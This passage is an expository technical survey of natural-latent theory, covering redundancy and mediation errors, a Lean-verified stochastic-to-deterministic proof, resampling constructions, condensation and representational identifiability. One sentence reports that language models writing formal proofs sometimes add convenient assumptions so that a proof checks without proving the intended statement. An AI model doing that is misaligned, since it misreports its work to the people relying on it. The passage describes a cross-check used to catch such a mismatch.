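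When the pieces share a lot of information, the opposite problem arises. David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to guarantee a lower bound on shared information much above log N. Suppose two cameras always show the same random million-bit message. A million samples will all be different. They would almost always all be different even if the messages came from a fixed but unknown list of 10¹³, in which case the cameras would share only 43 bits. Since the samples look the same either way, no method that is reliable in both cases can guarantee more than 43 bits.

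A predictor gives probabilities as well as samples. If X₁ is the earlier footage and X₂ the later, it can give P[x₂|x₁] directly. Mutual information also requires P[x₂], which we can approximate by averaging P[x₂|x₁] over K sampled versions of the earlier footage. If we include the footage that actually came before x₂ among the K versions, the estimate of the mutual information is too low on average and can never exceed log₂ K. If we leave it out, the estimate is too high on average. If the two estimates are far apart, the sample is too small. Estimating the mediation error requires the same calculation with every sample drawn given Λ, which takes a lot of computation if the value of Λ is rare.

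### Latents with noise in them

Measuring redundancy by H(Λ|X₁) penalises a latent for any detail that the observations leave undecided. The coin's exact bias has infinitely many digits, so its redundancy error is infinite however many flips there are. The weaker condition of 2023 asks only how much X₂ adds about the latent once X₁ is known:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = H(Λ|X₁) − H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent a **stochastic** natural latent if it meets mediation and this weaker condition in both directions, and a **deterministic** natural latent if it meets the entropy condition in place of the weaker one. The final term in the formula is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing both pieces. It can't be negative, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with errors no larger. For the coin's bias, each weaker redundancy error is half a bit, because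 doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2. The total error is about 1 bit, compared with 1.24 bits for the deterministic latent that uses intervals.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, used a bathroom to illustrate the two kinds of latent. The temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether your skin has goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from looking at the mirror. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, although you still don't know the temperature exactly. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, and whether it is in the range where the mirror fogs is a deterministic one. Another commenter pointed out that this works only if both signals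 change at about the same temperature.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because one can search for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. Each of the three is then a stochastic natural latent of the other two. But stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee of translation. A March 2025 draft of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, which used them, showed only that Bob's latent gives the right probabilities for Alice's, not that it determines the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell later called this guarantee much less satisfying.

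Noise can also hide a connection to the observables. Suppose Bob's latent includes a private coin toss, and Alice's is the XOR of that toss with one bit of X₁. Alice's latent alone gives no information about X₁, but the bit can be computed from both latents together. Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases by redrawing the latent from P[Λ|X] independently of everything else.

### From stochastic to deterministic: a failed proof and a new one

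If the conditions hold exactly, a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one. The probability table must split into blocks like those of the tray, and the block's label is the deterministic latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a stochastic natural latent with small errors likewise implies a deterministic one whose errors are at most a modest multiple as large. *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof in April 2025. In August, they announced their own proof, which bounds the errors at about 9 times the original ones.

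They first redrew the latent from P[Λ|X₂], so that X₂ alone gave as much information about it as X₁ and X₂ together. They then looked for a latent that was at least as good on every condition and couldn't be improved on one without getting worse on another. For such a latent, they argued, any two values that can both occur with the same X₂ imply the same probabilities for X₁. Merging those values makes no condition worse, and once all such values have been merged, X₂ determines the latent.

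The argument relied on the claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that redrawing increases the other errors by no more than a small factor. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the reward, but instead studied the proof to see whether they could improve its factor. After about 20 hours, they found that this step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error can grow by an arbitrarily large factor. Two weeks later, Lorell (2025) recovered a version of the step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by using that divergence instead of KL divergence.

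The failure did not affect the translation theorem, because the September 2025 paper requires deterministic latents from the start and the proofs in its appendices don't use the failed step. But it removed the reason for thinking that this requirement excludes little. For the next ten months, nobody knew whether some distributions had good stochastic natural latents but no good deterministic ones.

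Harwood and Gillen searched for such a distribution. For two binary observables, the、best deterministic latent in their search always had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For observables with three values each, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but had no proof, and their search often got stuck on latents that were only locally optimal.

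In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. It shows that there is one constant C that works for every distribution over two observables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ]

The proof gives C = 1771. Lorell produced it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, over about a month with the help of language models. He published no explanation in words and had not gone through the proof's internals carefully himself, so its main idea is still unclear. A reader's comment, generated with Claude Opus 5, lists some of the tools in a later version, including maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of one observable can have with any function of the other.

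Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended statement. A mismatch is a real risk when language models write the proof, since they sometimes add convenient assumptions. There is good evidence against a mismatch here, because another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand and found that Lorell's proof, with a little connecting code, also proved that version.

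Readers soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but a commenter has since reported a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948, so the experiments had missed the worst cases. Another proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on the number.

The theorem limits only the total error. A stricter version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error is no higher than the stochastic one's and only the redundancy errors may grow, is false. The two frames of the diamond give a counterexample. Take a latent that copies frame 1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.007 bits. A constant latent has a slightly higher mediation error, 0.320 bits, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits,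 about a hundred times those of the noisy latent. The theorem still holds easily, because the constant's total error is slightly lower than the noisy latent's.

A factor of 96 is still too large to help much in testing a candidate. The constant latent already has a total error of only I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem guarantees something better only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to less than 1/96 of the shared information. For Carol's two batches, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but the constant latent has a total error of 3.88 bits and the intervals have 1.24. A factor near 2 would make the guarantee useful for any stochastic latent whose errors add up to less than about half the shared information.

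The proof also gives no practical way to construct Γ. Someone with a good but noisy candidate still has to find a deterministic version, for example by rounding it or merging its values, and then measure the errors again. They also have to remeasure the errors after redrawing a latent from one piece, because redrawing can make the other errors far worse, even though the new proof re-established the conclusion.

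## Computing latents from the distribution and separating them into distinct things

A test needs a candidate latent, which a person can supply for a coin. But someone who wants to learn what a predictor expects can't always guess the right variable in advance. Wentworth's methods for calculating latents without guessing them all work by disturbing the observations and checking what information survives.

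### Information that survives a distance

Wentworth's telephone theorem (*The Telephone Theorem*, 2021) is named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the state of a toaster and M₁, M₂, … the states of successive layers of air around it.

Suppose the toaster's state is two fair bits. Each layer copies the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 1%. Every layer has the full 1 bit of information about the first bit. Information about the second falls to 0.92 bits after one layer, 0.56 after ten and 0.013 after a hundred, and it approaches zero as the number of layers grows.

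A lemma in Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives the exact condition. No information about M₀ is lost between M₁ and M₂ if and only if

P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂) for every m₁ and m₂ that can occur together

Someone who sees either layer can therefore calculate the same probabilities for the toaster. Those probabilities are a function of M₁ and also of M₂, so they are a redundant latent of the two layers.

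The rest of the theorem is close to a tautology. Information about the toaster can only fall from one layer to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. If the chance of flipping the bit shrinks fast enough with distance, some information about the bit survives forever, even though every layer might flip it.

The theorem is also inconvenient for video because it starts from one source and follows one sequence of layers. A different source may need a different summary, and a video's pixels don't come arranged in layers around a source.

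### Redrawing one piece at a time

Wentworth's next method, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), needs no layers. He starts with the genomes of two random people. If someone threw one genome away, they could recover most of it from the other, and the recoverable part is the redundant information.

With many observables, one picks a piece, discards it, redraws it from its distribution given all the others, and then repeats this with other pieces. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and statisticians use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. Wentworth asks what the current state still reveals about the original one. Redrawing a piece erases details that were only in that piece, but information shared by many pieces is restored from the others.

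The information shared among 1,000 flips of Carol's coin of unknown bias lasts through many redraws. Redrawing a flip erases its original result, but the number of heads changes much more slowly. Each redraw of a randomly chosen flip multiplies the expected difference between the number of heads and 500 by 1 − 2/(1000 × 1001), so halving that difference takes about 347 rounds of 1,000 redraws.

Even the number of heads is eventually lost, because with finitely many pieces only exactly conserved information lasts forever. Wentworth's theorems avoid this by letting the number of pieces go to infinity. Real videos are finite, so a person has to choose when to stop.

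Redrawing pieces one at a time can also preserve too much. If a speck appears only in frames 192 and 193, then whenever one of them is redrawn, the speck returns because the other frame still shows it. Wentworth proposes also redrawing small groups of pieces together. Redrawing both frames at once removes the speck, since no other frame shows it.

### Redrawing every piece once

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the long sequence of redraws with a single step. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* defines a latent X′ with one part for each observable. Part i is drawn from the distribution of Xᵢ given all the other original pieces:

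P[X′ = x′ | X = x] = ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ]

Here X₋ᵢ means every piece except Xᵢ. All the redraws use the original values, so errors don't build up from one redraw to the next.

For an exact example, take three pieces that each contain two bits. The first bit is a fair bit S that all three share, and the second is a private fair bit. One draw might look like this:

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
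|---|---|---|---|
| **Original (X)** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Redrawn (X′)** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Redrawing a piece keeps the shared bit, because the other two pieces determine it, but draws a new random private bit, because the other two give no information about it. X′ therefore has 4 bits of entropy but only 1 bit of information about X. It is an exact stochastic natural latent because the original pieces are independent given X′, and because, given any one original piece, the other two add no information about X′.

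X′ isn't a deterministic latent, because three of its bits are new noise that can't be determined from X. To remove the noise, we merge the values of X′ that imply the same distribution over X. The 16 possible values imply only two distributions, one for each value of S, so the merged variable is S.

### What the resampling theorem guarantees

For most latents, one has to check mediation and redundancy separately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that for X′, a small redundancy error is enough:

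I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ|X′) ≤ I(X′;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ)

The left side is the dependence between a piece and the rest that X′ fails to explain, and the right side is the redundancy error. By the chain rule, the total information that Xᵢ and X′ together give about X₋ᵢ equals both I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ) plus the redundancy error and I(X′;X₋ᵢ) plus the unexplained dependence. X′ contains X′ᵢ, which was drawn to have the same joint distribution with X₋ᵢ as Xᵢ has, so I(X′;X₋ᵢ) is at least I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ). The unexplained dependence therefore can't exceed the redundancy error.

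Their main theorem applies to any latent Λ over three pieces, including ones nobody has thought of. If Λ has a mediation error of at most ε_med and redundancy errors (in the weaker sense that allows noise) of at most ε_red, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. So if X′ has a large redundancy error, no very good natural latent exists.

The reason is that each piece nearly determines what matters about Λ, and Λ separates the pieces, so any one piece nearly separates the other two:

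I(X₁;X₂|X₃) ≤ I(X₁;Λ|X₃) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ,X₃) ≤ ε_red + ε_med

Once X₁ is known, X₂ and X₃ add only a limited amount of information about each part of X′. For X′₂, they add at most ε_red + ε_med, because X′₂ was drawn using X₁ and X₃ and is related to them exactly as X₂ is. The same bound holds for X′₃. X′₁ is harder to bound because it was drawn using X₂ and X₃, but a few more steps of the same kind give a limit of 3(ε_red + ε_med). Adding the three bounds gives 5(ε_red + ε_med), slightly better than the published bound for most latents.

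The mistake that Harwood and Gillen found in 2025 doesn't affect the guarantee for three pieces. Their counterexamples concern redrawing a latent from one observable, and the steps above redraw only the observables, never Λ. The mistake does matter with two pieces, because redrawing X₁ from X₂ while keeping Λ produces the same joint distribution as redrawing Λ from X₂ while keeping X₁, which is the step that failed. Wentworth and Lorell's proof doesn't cover two pieces, and they hoped that someone would find a proof that did.

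The constants 9 and 7 do not hold for every number of pieces. For example, 24 random bits whose sum is always even are only 1 bit away from independence, so a constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error. Any 23 of the bits determine the last one, so X′ is an exact copy of X. Knowing a single bit therefore leaves 22 bits of X′ unknown, while the formula would allow at most 9. To use the guarantee for a long video, one should first group the frames into three blocks.

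### A test with 24 measurements

Wentworth and Lorell checked the construction on a case where every quantity has a formula. A hidden number θ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and 24 instruments each measure it with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. Their program constructed X′ using only the joint distribution of the measurements, and they compared the errors of X′ with those of θ.

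| Error, in bits | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy (from one measurement) | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy (from all but one) | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The figures for θ follow from its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Precision starts at 1 and rises by 4 with each measurement, so it is 5 after one measurement, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24. The strong redundancy error is ½ log₂(97/5), or 2.139 bits, and the weak one is ½ log₂(97/93), or 0.030 bits.

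The 24 measurements are 24.6 bits away from being independent, and X′ explains all but 0.001 of those bits. X′ also matches θ on redundancy without having been given θ, but the redundancy error of 2.13 bits is large. One measurement supplies only 1.16 of the 3.30 bits that all 24 supply about θ, so neither latent is close to natural over single measurements. In this case, where the formulas are exact and nothing has to be estimated, the construction can find a latent as good as the known one.

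Wentworth and Lorell also concluded that this system has no latent with 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. The even-sum example shows that we can't rely on those constants for 24 pieces. If we group the measurements into three blocks of eight, the redundancy error is 0.778 bits for θ and 0.750 for X′. The theorem then excludes any latent with 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 0.750. It excludes a latent with perfect mediation only if the redundancy error is below 0.107 bits, about a seventh of θ's, so it doesn't rule out a latent much better than θ.

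### Resampling from a neural predictor

Formulas for the redraws exist for normal distributions but not for a neural network. Most predictors of text and many predictors of video work from left to right and give the probability of each piece given the earlier ones. X′ needs the probability of each piece given the earlier and the later ones. By Bayes' rule,

P[xᵢ | all other pieces] ∝ P[xᵢ | earlier pieces] × P[later pieces | earlier pieces, xᵢ]

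We can draw several candidates for piece i from the predictor, then weight each by how probable it makes the later pieces that occurred. With three frames of the diamond, suppose frames 1 and 3 show a flaw and we are redrawing frame 2. Given only frame 1, the predictor assigns probability 0.82 to frame 2 showing a flaw. If it does, frame 3 shows one with probability 0.89, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.73 for a flaw in frame 2 and 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 for no flaw, so the new frame 2 shows a flaw with probability 0.73/0.82, or 0.89.

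This takes little computation for single bits, but with a 1,000-frame video and 100 candidates per frame, scoring all the later frames for every candidate takes about 50 million frame predictions to produce one draw of X′. Large blocks take even more, because nearly every candidate for the first block contradicts the later ones. The computation grows with the amount of shared information there is to find. If the first block shares 40 bits with the others, it takes roughly 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion, to get one that fits.

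One could instead start from the actual block, make small random changes, and accept or reject each according to the predictor's probabilities. Stopping too early would leave details specific to the original block in the redrawn one, making the latent look less redundant than it is. A model trained to fill gaps gives the probabilities directly, but it is a different predictor with a different distribution.

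A left-to-right predictor can produce another latent with less computation. The last of the three blocks has no later pieces, so redrawing it takes one ordinary sample of how the video might have continued. By the inequalities above, this new ending alone has redundancy errors of at most 3(ε_med + ε_red) and a mediation error of at most 4(ε_med + ε_red). It is usually less accurate than the full X′. For the three blocks of measurements, it leaves 0.68 of the 4.27 bits of dependence unexplained, whereas X′ leaves 0.08. With either method, one still has to estimate the information between large blocks of video, which is difficult, before claiming that a latent is good or that no better one exists.

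A reader asked how researchers might apply the method to the language model Llama. Wentworth expected they would usually take some internal signal, found by any method, and check whether it satisfies the conditions. He had once thought of resampling as the main way to find latents, but now thought it useful mainly for ruling out better ones. For instance, someone designing an artificial environment with known natural latents would want to be sure it contained no others. He left open whether the checks on a real network should use samples or an analysis of how the network works.

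### One summary for everything

Suppose the computation succeeds and returns the natural latent of the vault's footage. The result is a single summary that contains the diamond, the wall and the lighting together, in a fairly arbitrary code. In 2022 Wentworth considered this the biggest open problem after the amount of computation required.

The conditions cannot separate a latent into distinct things, because they depend only on what information the latent contains. In the two-frame video with a flaw and a stain, the natural latent is two fair bits. We could record them as "flaw" and "stain", or as "flaw" and "exactly one of the two marks is present". The second pair contains the same information and its bits are also independent, but a person who received it would find its second variable baffling.

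Wentworth proposed redrawing some pieces more often than others and watching which information fades first. If we redraw the pixels that show the diamond more often, information about the diamond should disappear sooner, while information about the wall should last as long as before. Two of Carol's coins, flipped 1,000 times each, behave this way. If we redraw every flip of the first coin ten times as often, its number of heads moves halfway to 500 in about 35 rounds instead of 347, and the second coin is unaffected. If we instead redraw the odd-numbered flips of both coins more often, information about both coins fades together, which doesn't help us separate them.

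The same test would distinguish the two ways of recording the marks. The flaw fades when we redraw the diamond's pixels often, and the stain fades when we redraw the wall's. Whether exactly one mark is present fades in both cases.

This method works only when the pieces of information are in different places. Everything visible in the same pixels, such as the diamond's cut and its colour, would fade at the same rate. One also has to choose which pixels to redraw more often without already knowing where the diamond is, perhaps by trying many small regions. As of 2022, Wentworth had not worked out the mathematics, and he suspected that separating the summary might require another formulation of natural abstraction.

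### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat proposed a different formulation in his 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts*. The formulation gives each latent a scope, which is the set of observables the latent helps to describe, and defines a score for the whole arrangement.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the score with an information desk. Clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. An arrangement of notebooks is judged only by how much text the clerks fetch, and less is better. If everything is in one notebook, a clerk has to fetch all of it even for a simple question. If each question has a separate notebook, shared material is repeated, and a clerk answering several questions fetches it more than once. The best arrangement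 puts shared material in its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

In the mathematical version, the observables X₁, X₂, ... take the place of the questions. There can be a latent Y_B for each set B of observables, and the latents whose scopes include i must together determine Xᵢ. To answer a query about a set A, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps A. The cost is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_B | all latents whose scopes strictly contain B), summed over every B that overlaps A

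Using the latents with larger scopes as context adds nothing to the score, because one reads them anyway. The score is always at least H(X_A), the entropy of the observables in the query. If it equals H(X_A) for every query, the arrangement is a perfect condensation.

The four patches of the two-frame video have no natural latent, but they do have a perfect condensation with four latents. The flaw's scope is the two left patches, the stain's scope is the two right patches, and the scope of each frame's brightness is the two patches of that frame. Answering a query about both patches of frame 1 requires reading the flaw, the stain and that frame's brightness. This takes 3 bits, which is the minimum because it equals the entropy of those patches. A query about opposite corners requires reading all 4 bits, which is also the minimum.

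If we replace "flaw" with "exactly one mark is present", a left patch can be reconstructed from the new variable only with the help of the stain, so the stain's scope must grow to include the left patches. A query about the two left patches then takes 4 bits, although their entropy is 3 bits. The score picks out the flaw and the stain as separate things, which the natural latent conditions could not do.

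If the observables are whole frames, however, the flaw and the stain have the same scope, and condensation combines them in one latent. The diamond's cut and colour also stay mixed if every relevant patch shows both. Condensation separates information by where it appears, so the choice of observables matters at least as much as it does for natural latents.

### When two condensations must agree

A perfect condensation must satisfy conditions that resemble redundancy and mediation. Any single observable in a latent's scope must determine that latent. Given the latents with larger scopes, each latent must also be independent of all others except those whose scopes lie inside its own.

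Eisenstat's correspondence theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope, the latent with that scope and those with larger scopes containing it in one model together determine the corresponding collection in the other. Individual latents need not match. Suppose three observables share a bit T, and the first two also share another bit U. One model can store U as the latent for the first two, while another stores whether U differs from T. Their scores are equal because anyone who reads the latent for the first two observables also reads T. Both models determine the pair (T, U), but in the second, recovering U requires T.

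Natural latents are the special case of condensation with one shared latent. A natural latent over all the observables can be turned into a condensation with at most about twice the error by giving it the largest scope and putting each observable's remaining details in a latent of its own. Conversely, one can collect all the latents in a condensation that have more than one observable in their scope. Given these latents, the observables are nearly independent, and one can recover the latents with any single observable missing. One can recover them from a single observable only if smaller groups of observables share little structure.

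The lock with two dials has no perfect condensation when its third observable is whether the dials differ. Any two of the three observables are independent, so a latent that two of them each determine would have to be constant. The remaining latents each describe only one observable and would have to be independent of one another, but the three observables together are not independent. Demski also points out that the score ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk may need an enormous calculation to get an answer from very short notebooks.

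Real data will rarely allow a perfect score, but the theorem has an approximate version. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes conditions under which two approximate condensations should match latent for latent. Each latent must be recoverable from enough of the observables in its scope, and the scopes of different latents must differ by more than a minimum number of observables. In his example, each observation is the sum of a roll of two dice from a set with unknown biases. If each die contributes to many observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases can be recovered separately. He calls this example rather artificial and wants better ones.

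He also gives reasons to doubt that the colours in a visual scene meet these conditions. A tree's position affects a large region of an image, and the shape of a branch affects a smaller one. To separate them, we must be able to work out the tree's position without looking at the branch. That is reasonable if the tree is much larger than the branch, but many scenes have structure at every size in between. For random walks, Eisenstat expects a weaker kind of agreement, in which a few latents in one model together determine each latent in the other. This seems a serious limitation for the vault, whose owner wants to ask about one object in a picture.

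### Trying condensation on a language model

Eisenstat's paper defines a good arrangement but gives no algorithm for finding one. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) used the score to compare arrangements from other methods. In a small example, three words are all chosen from the same topic, either animals or tools. Storing the topic once for all three words gives a perfect score. Storing it for only the last two adds a bit when someone asks about the first two, because the first word's own latent then has to repeat the topic.

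Kirchner trained a four-layer network on such words, and a weighted sum of its activations gave the topic with perfect accuracy. Finding the topic's scope required a separate step. Removing the topic from the network worsens its predictions of the second and third words but not of the first, because it predicts the first word before it has any evidence of the topic. Judging the scope by this effect would therefore leave out the first word. Kirchner instead measured which words shared information with the topic, and this gave the correct scope.

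He then compared sparse autoencoders, which look for rarely active features, with principal component analysis and random directions as ways of finding candidate latents in activations. He used 50,000 short pieces of text and turned each candidate into an on/off variable. On artificial data with seven known latents, each "on" 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement in score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature was active for "once upon a time there was a".

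Principal component analysis clearly performed best when the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The sparse autoencoder used its few on/off variables to represent single words, while principal component analysis divided the list into large groups, which conveys more information with the same number of variables. On random passages from the web, no method improved the score by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to his choice of observables, since the fifth word of one passage has no particular connection with the fifth word of another.

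The results suggest that methods score higher when their variables have the same form as the shared information. They are not evidence for the correspondence theorem, because Kirchner did not check whether two good arrangements found the same latents. To check this, he suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing them.

### Separating latents by intervening

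Researchers in causal representation learning try to separate latents by using more than one distribution. Suppose a lamp's brightness Z₁ and a crane's position Z₂ are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the pixels are X = aZ₁ + bZ₂, where a and b are lists of numbers. The covariance of the pixels is aaᵀ + bbᵀ. The variables (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 are also independent with variance 1, and they explain the footage equally well. No amount of footage from this distribution can show which pair is the lamp and the crane.

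Suppose a plan doubles the lamp's range of variation and leaves the crane's unchanged. The variance of Z₁ rises from 1 to 4, so the covariance of the pixels increases by 3aaᵀ. This increase determines a up to sign, and subtracting aaᵀ from the original covariance gives bbᵀ, so one intervention is enough to separate the lamp from the crane.

In more general cases, the latents may affect one another. A perfect intervention sets a latent independently of its usual causes. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that if all the relationships are linear, one perfect intervention on each latent is sufficient to recover the latents individually, and in the worst case necessary. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues showed in the same year that without assuming linearity, two different perfect interventions on each latent are sufficient, given some technical conditions. Neither result requires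 knowing which latent each intervention changed.

The vault's predictor is unusually convenient here because it gives a distribution for every plan, including plans nobody will carry out. If it treats actions as interventions, the owner can compare as many of these distributions as computing time allows. But the plans can change only what the vault's actuators can change. The vault may have a lamp switch and a crane motor, but no actuator controls whether the diamond has a flaw. Many plans also change several things at once, so they don't meet these theorems' requirements for interventions.

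Weaker kinds of variation can sometimes replace interventions. If concepts correspond to linear directions in a learned representation, data selected according to the concepts can be enough, and separating n concepts takes about n + 2 such selections. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that comparing classes of data can recover hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming a particular form for the concepts or their effects. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, comparing particular classes can still recover those. For the vault, the classes might be footage of different rooms and diamonds, which would provide variation in flaws that no actuator can provide.

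For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which the model's representation of a text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. The next words must be varied enough, and the text must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Separating the concepts is then a linear problem, but the result doesn't cover concepts that the text leaves in doubt, such as the diamond's location if a screen hid it.

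We can also do without a second distribution by assuming something about how concepts combine. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2025) assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. In the simplest version, changing the diamond and the wall together alters each pixel by the sum of the two separate effects, while the effects of changing two parts of the diamond need not add up. The simplest version fails for lighting, because a brighter lamp multiplies the effect of a change to anything it shines on. The general version allows interactions between concepts up to a chosen level of complexity, as long as interactions within a concept are more complex.

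## Asking how far predictions fix what is inside the network

The methods so far work on the predictor's probabilities, so a latent they find may have no counterpart in the network that produces those probabilities. Three claims about a latent need separate evidence.

A latent is **implied** if one can compute it from the predictor's distribution. It is **represented** if a simple rule, such as a weighted sum, recovers its value from the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another), including on inputs not used to find the rule. It is **used** if the predictions depend on those activations as they should depend on the latent. For example, overwriting "flawed" with "not flawed" in the activations would then change the forecast to match.

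A lookup table shows how a latent can be implied without being represented or used. In a ten-frame video where each frame either shows a flaw or does not, there are 1,023 possible histories before a frame, counting the empty one. A table with one probability for each history could reproduce the predictor's probabilities exactly. Its distribution implies the diamond's condition to within a small fraction of a bit, but none of its 1,023 numbers stands for the diamond. One could work out the condition from the row number, but only by the same inference one would make from the video itself.

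The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent puts some constraint on a network. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the later steps can access the earlier text only through activations stored while processing it. Those activations are therefore a mediator between the earlier and later text, so they determine any latent that is redundant across the two. But Wentworth and Lorell don't limit how complicated the function from the mediator to the latent may be, and an encrypted copy of the earlier text would also be a mediator. To learn more, we have to study how particular networks turn activations into probabilities.

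### Networks with identical predictions

Most next-token predictors end in the same way. The network turns the text so far, x, into a list of d numbers, f(x), and has another list of d numbers, g(y), for each possible next token y. The probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. If y₀ is any fixed token, then

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

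Suppose another network, with lists f′ and g′ of the same length, gives the same probabilities. The left side is then the same for both. Choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the other network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x)

A single matrix therefore converts one network's final list into the other's for every text. The argument requires the **diversity condition**, which is that the lists f(x) and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) each span all d dimensions. This requires at least d + 1 tokens. Language models usually have many more. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000.

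In the example of the possibly flawed diamond, suppose d is 1 and the only tokens are "flaw" and "no flaw". The final layer is then a single number, which must be proportional to the log odds that the next frame shows a flaw. Those log odds are 0 at the start, 1.52 after one frame with a flaw and 2.09 after two. The probability that the diamond itself is flawed is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988 at the same points. Neither this probability nor its log odds is a linear function of the final number. Identical predictions therefore fix the final layer up to a constant factor here, but they don't make the latent a weighted sum of it.

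*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have lists of different lengths. A matrix then relates only the parts of the lists that affect the probabilities. If the tokens' lists all have the same third entry, for example, the third entry of f(x) cancels out of the probabilities, and a network can store anything there. It could even store the diamond's condition, in which case the final layer would represent the condition perfectly, but the step that produces the probabilities wouldn't use it.

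Some facts about representation do follow from the predictions. Suppose that a weighted sum of the final list for a text, plus a constant, equals the log ratio of the probabilities the network would give to "yes" and "no" if someone added the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues prove that every network with the same distribution then has such a sum, provided the original sum relies only on parts of the list that affect predictions. The result concerns the answer the network would give, which may be wrong.

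Identical predictions don't guarantee other regularities. The difference between the lists for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", but networks with the same distribution must share this pattern only in the components that affect the output. Researchers also find the pattern when they plot whole lists by the directions in which they vary most. Large differences in the irrelevant components would hide it in these plots. Identical predictions can't explain why those differences are small, so something about training or architecture seems to keep them small.

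The networks must also agree about every token after every text, including texts nobody would write. The result covers only the final layer. There is still no corresponding theory for earlier layers, where a network might calculate what is happening in the vault.

### Networks with nearly identical predictions

Two separately trained networks will almost never agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two networks of this kind can have arbitrarily small KL divergence while their final layers are far from linearly related. Their construction needs at least d + 1 labels.

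For example, with d = 2 and four labels, the lists for automobile, truck, ship and horse can be placed in that order around a circle of radius ρ, each at right angles to its neighbours. For each picture x, f(x) has length 1 and points in the direction of its label's list. A second network has ship and horse swapped, along with the f(x) vectors of their pictures. No matrix can convert one arrangement into the other, because automobile and ship point in opposite directions in the first network but are at right angles in the second, and a matrix would have to keep them opposite.

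For a picture of an automobile, both networks give the highest probability to "automobile" and agree on the probability of "truck". They differ only in which of "ship" and "horse" is less likely. With ρ = 3, the correct label gets a probability of 0.91 and the KL divergence is 0.19 bits. Increasing ρ to 10 raises that probability to 0.9999 and lowers the divergence to 0.0007 bits, without changing the pictures' lists.

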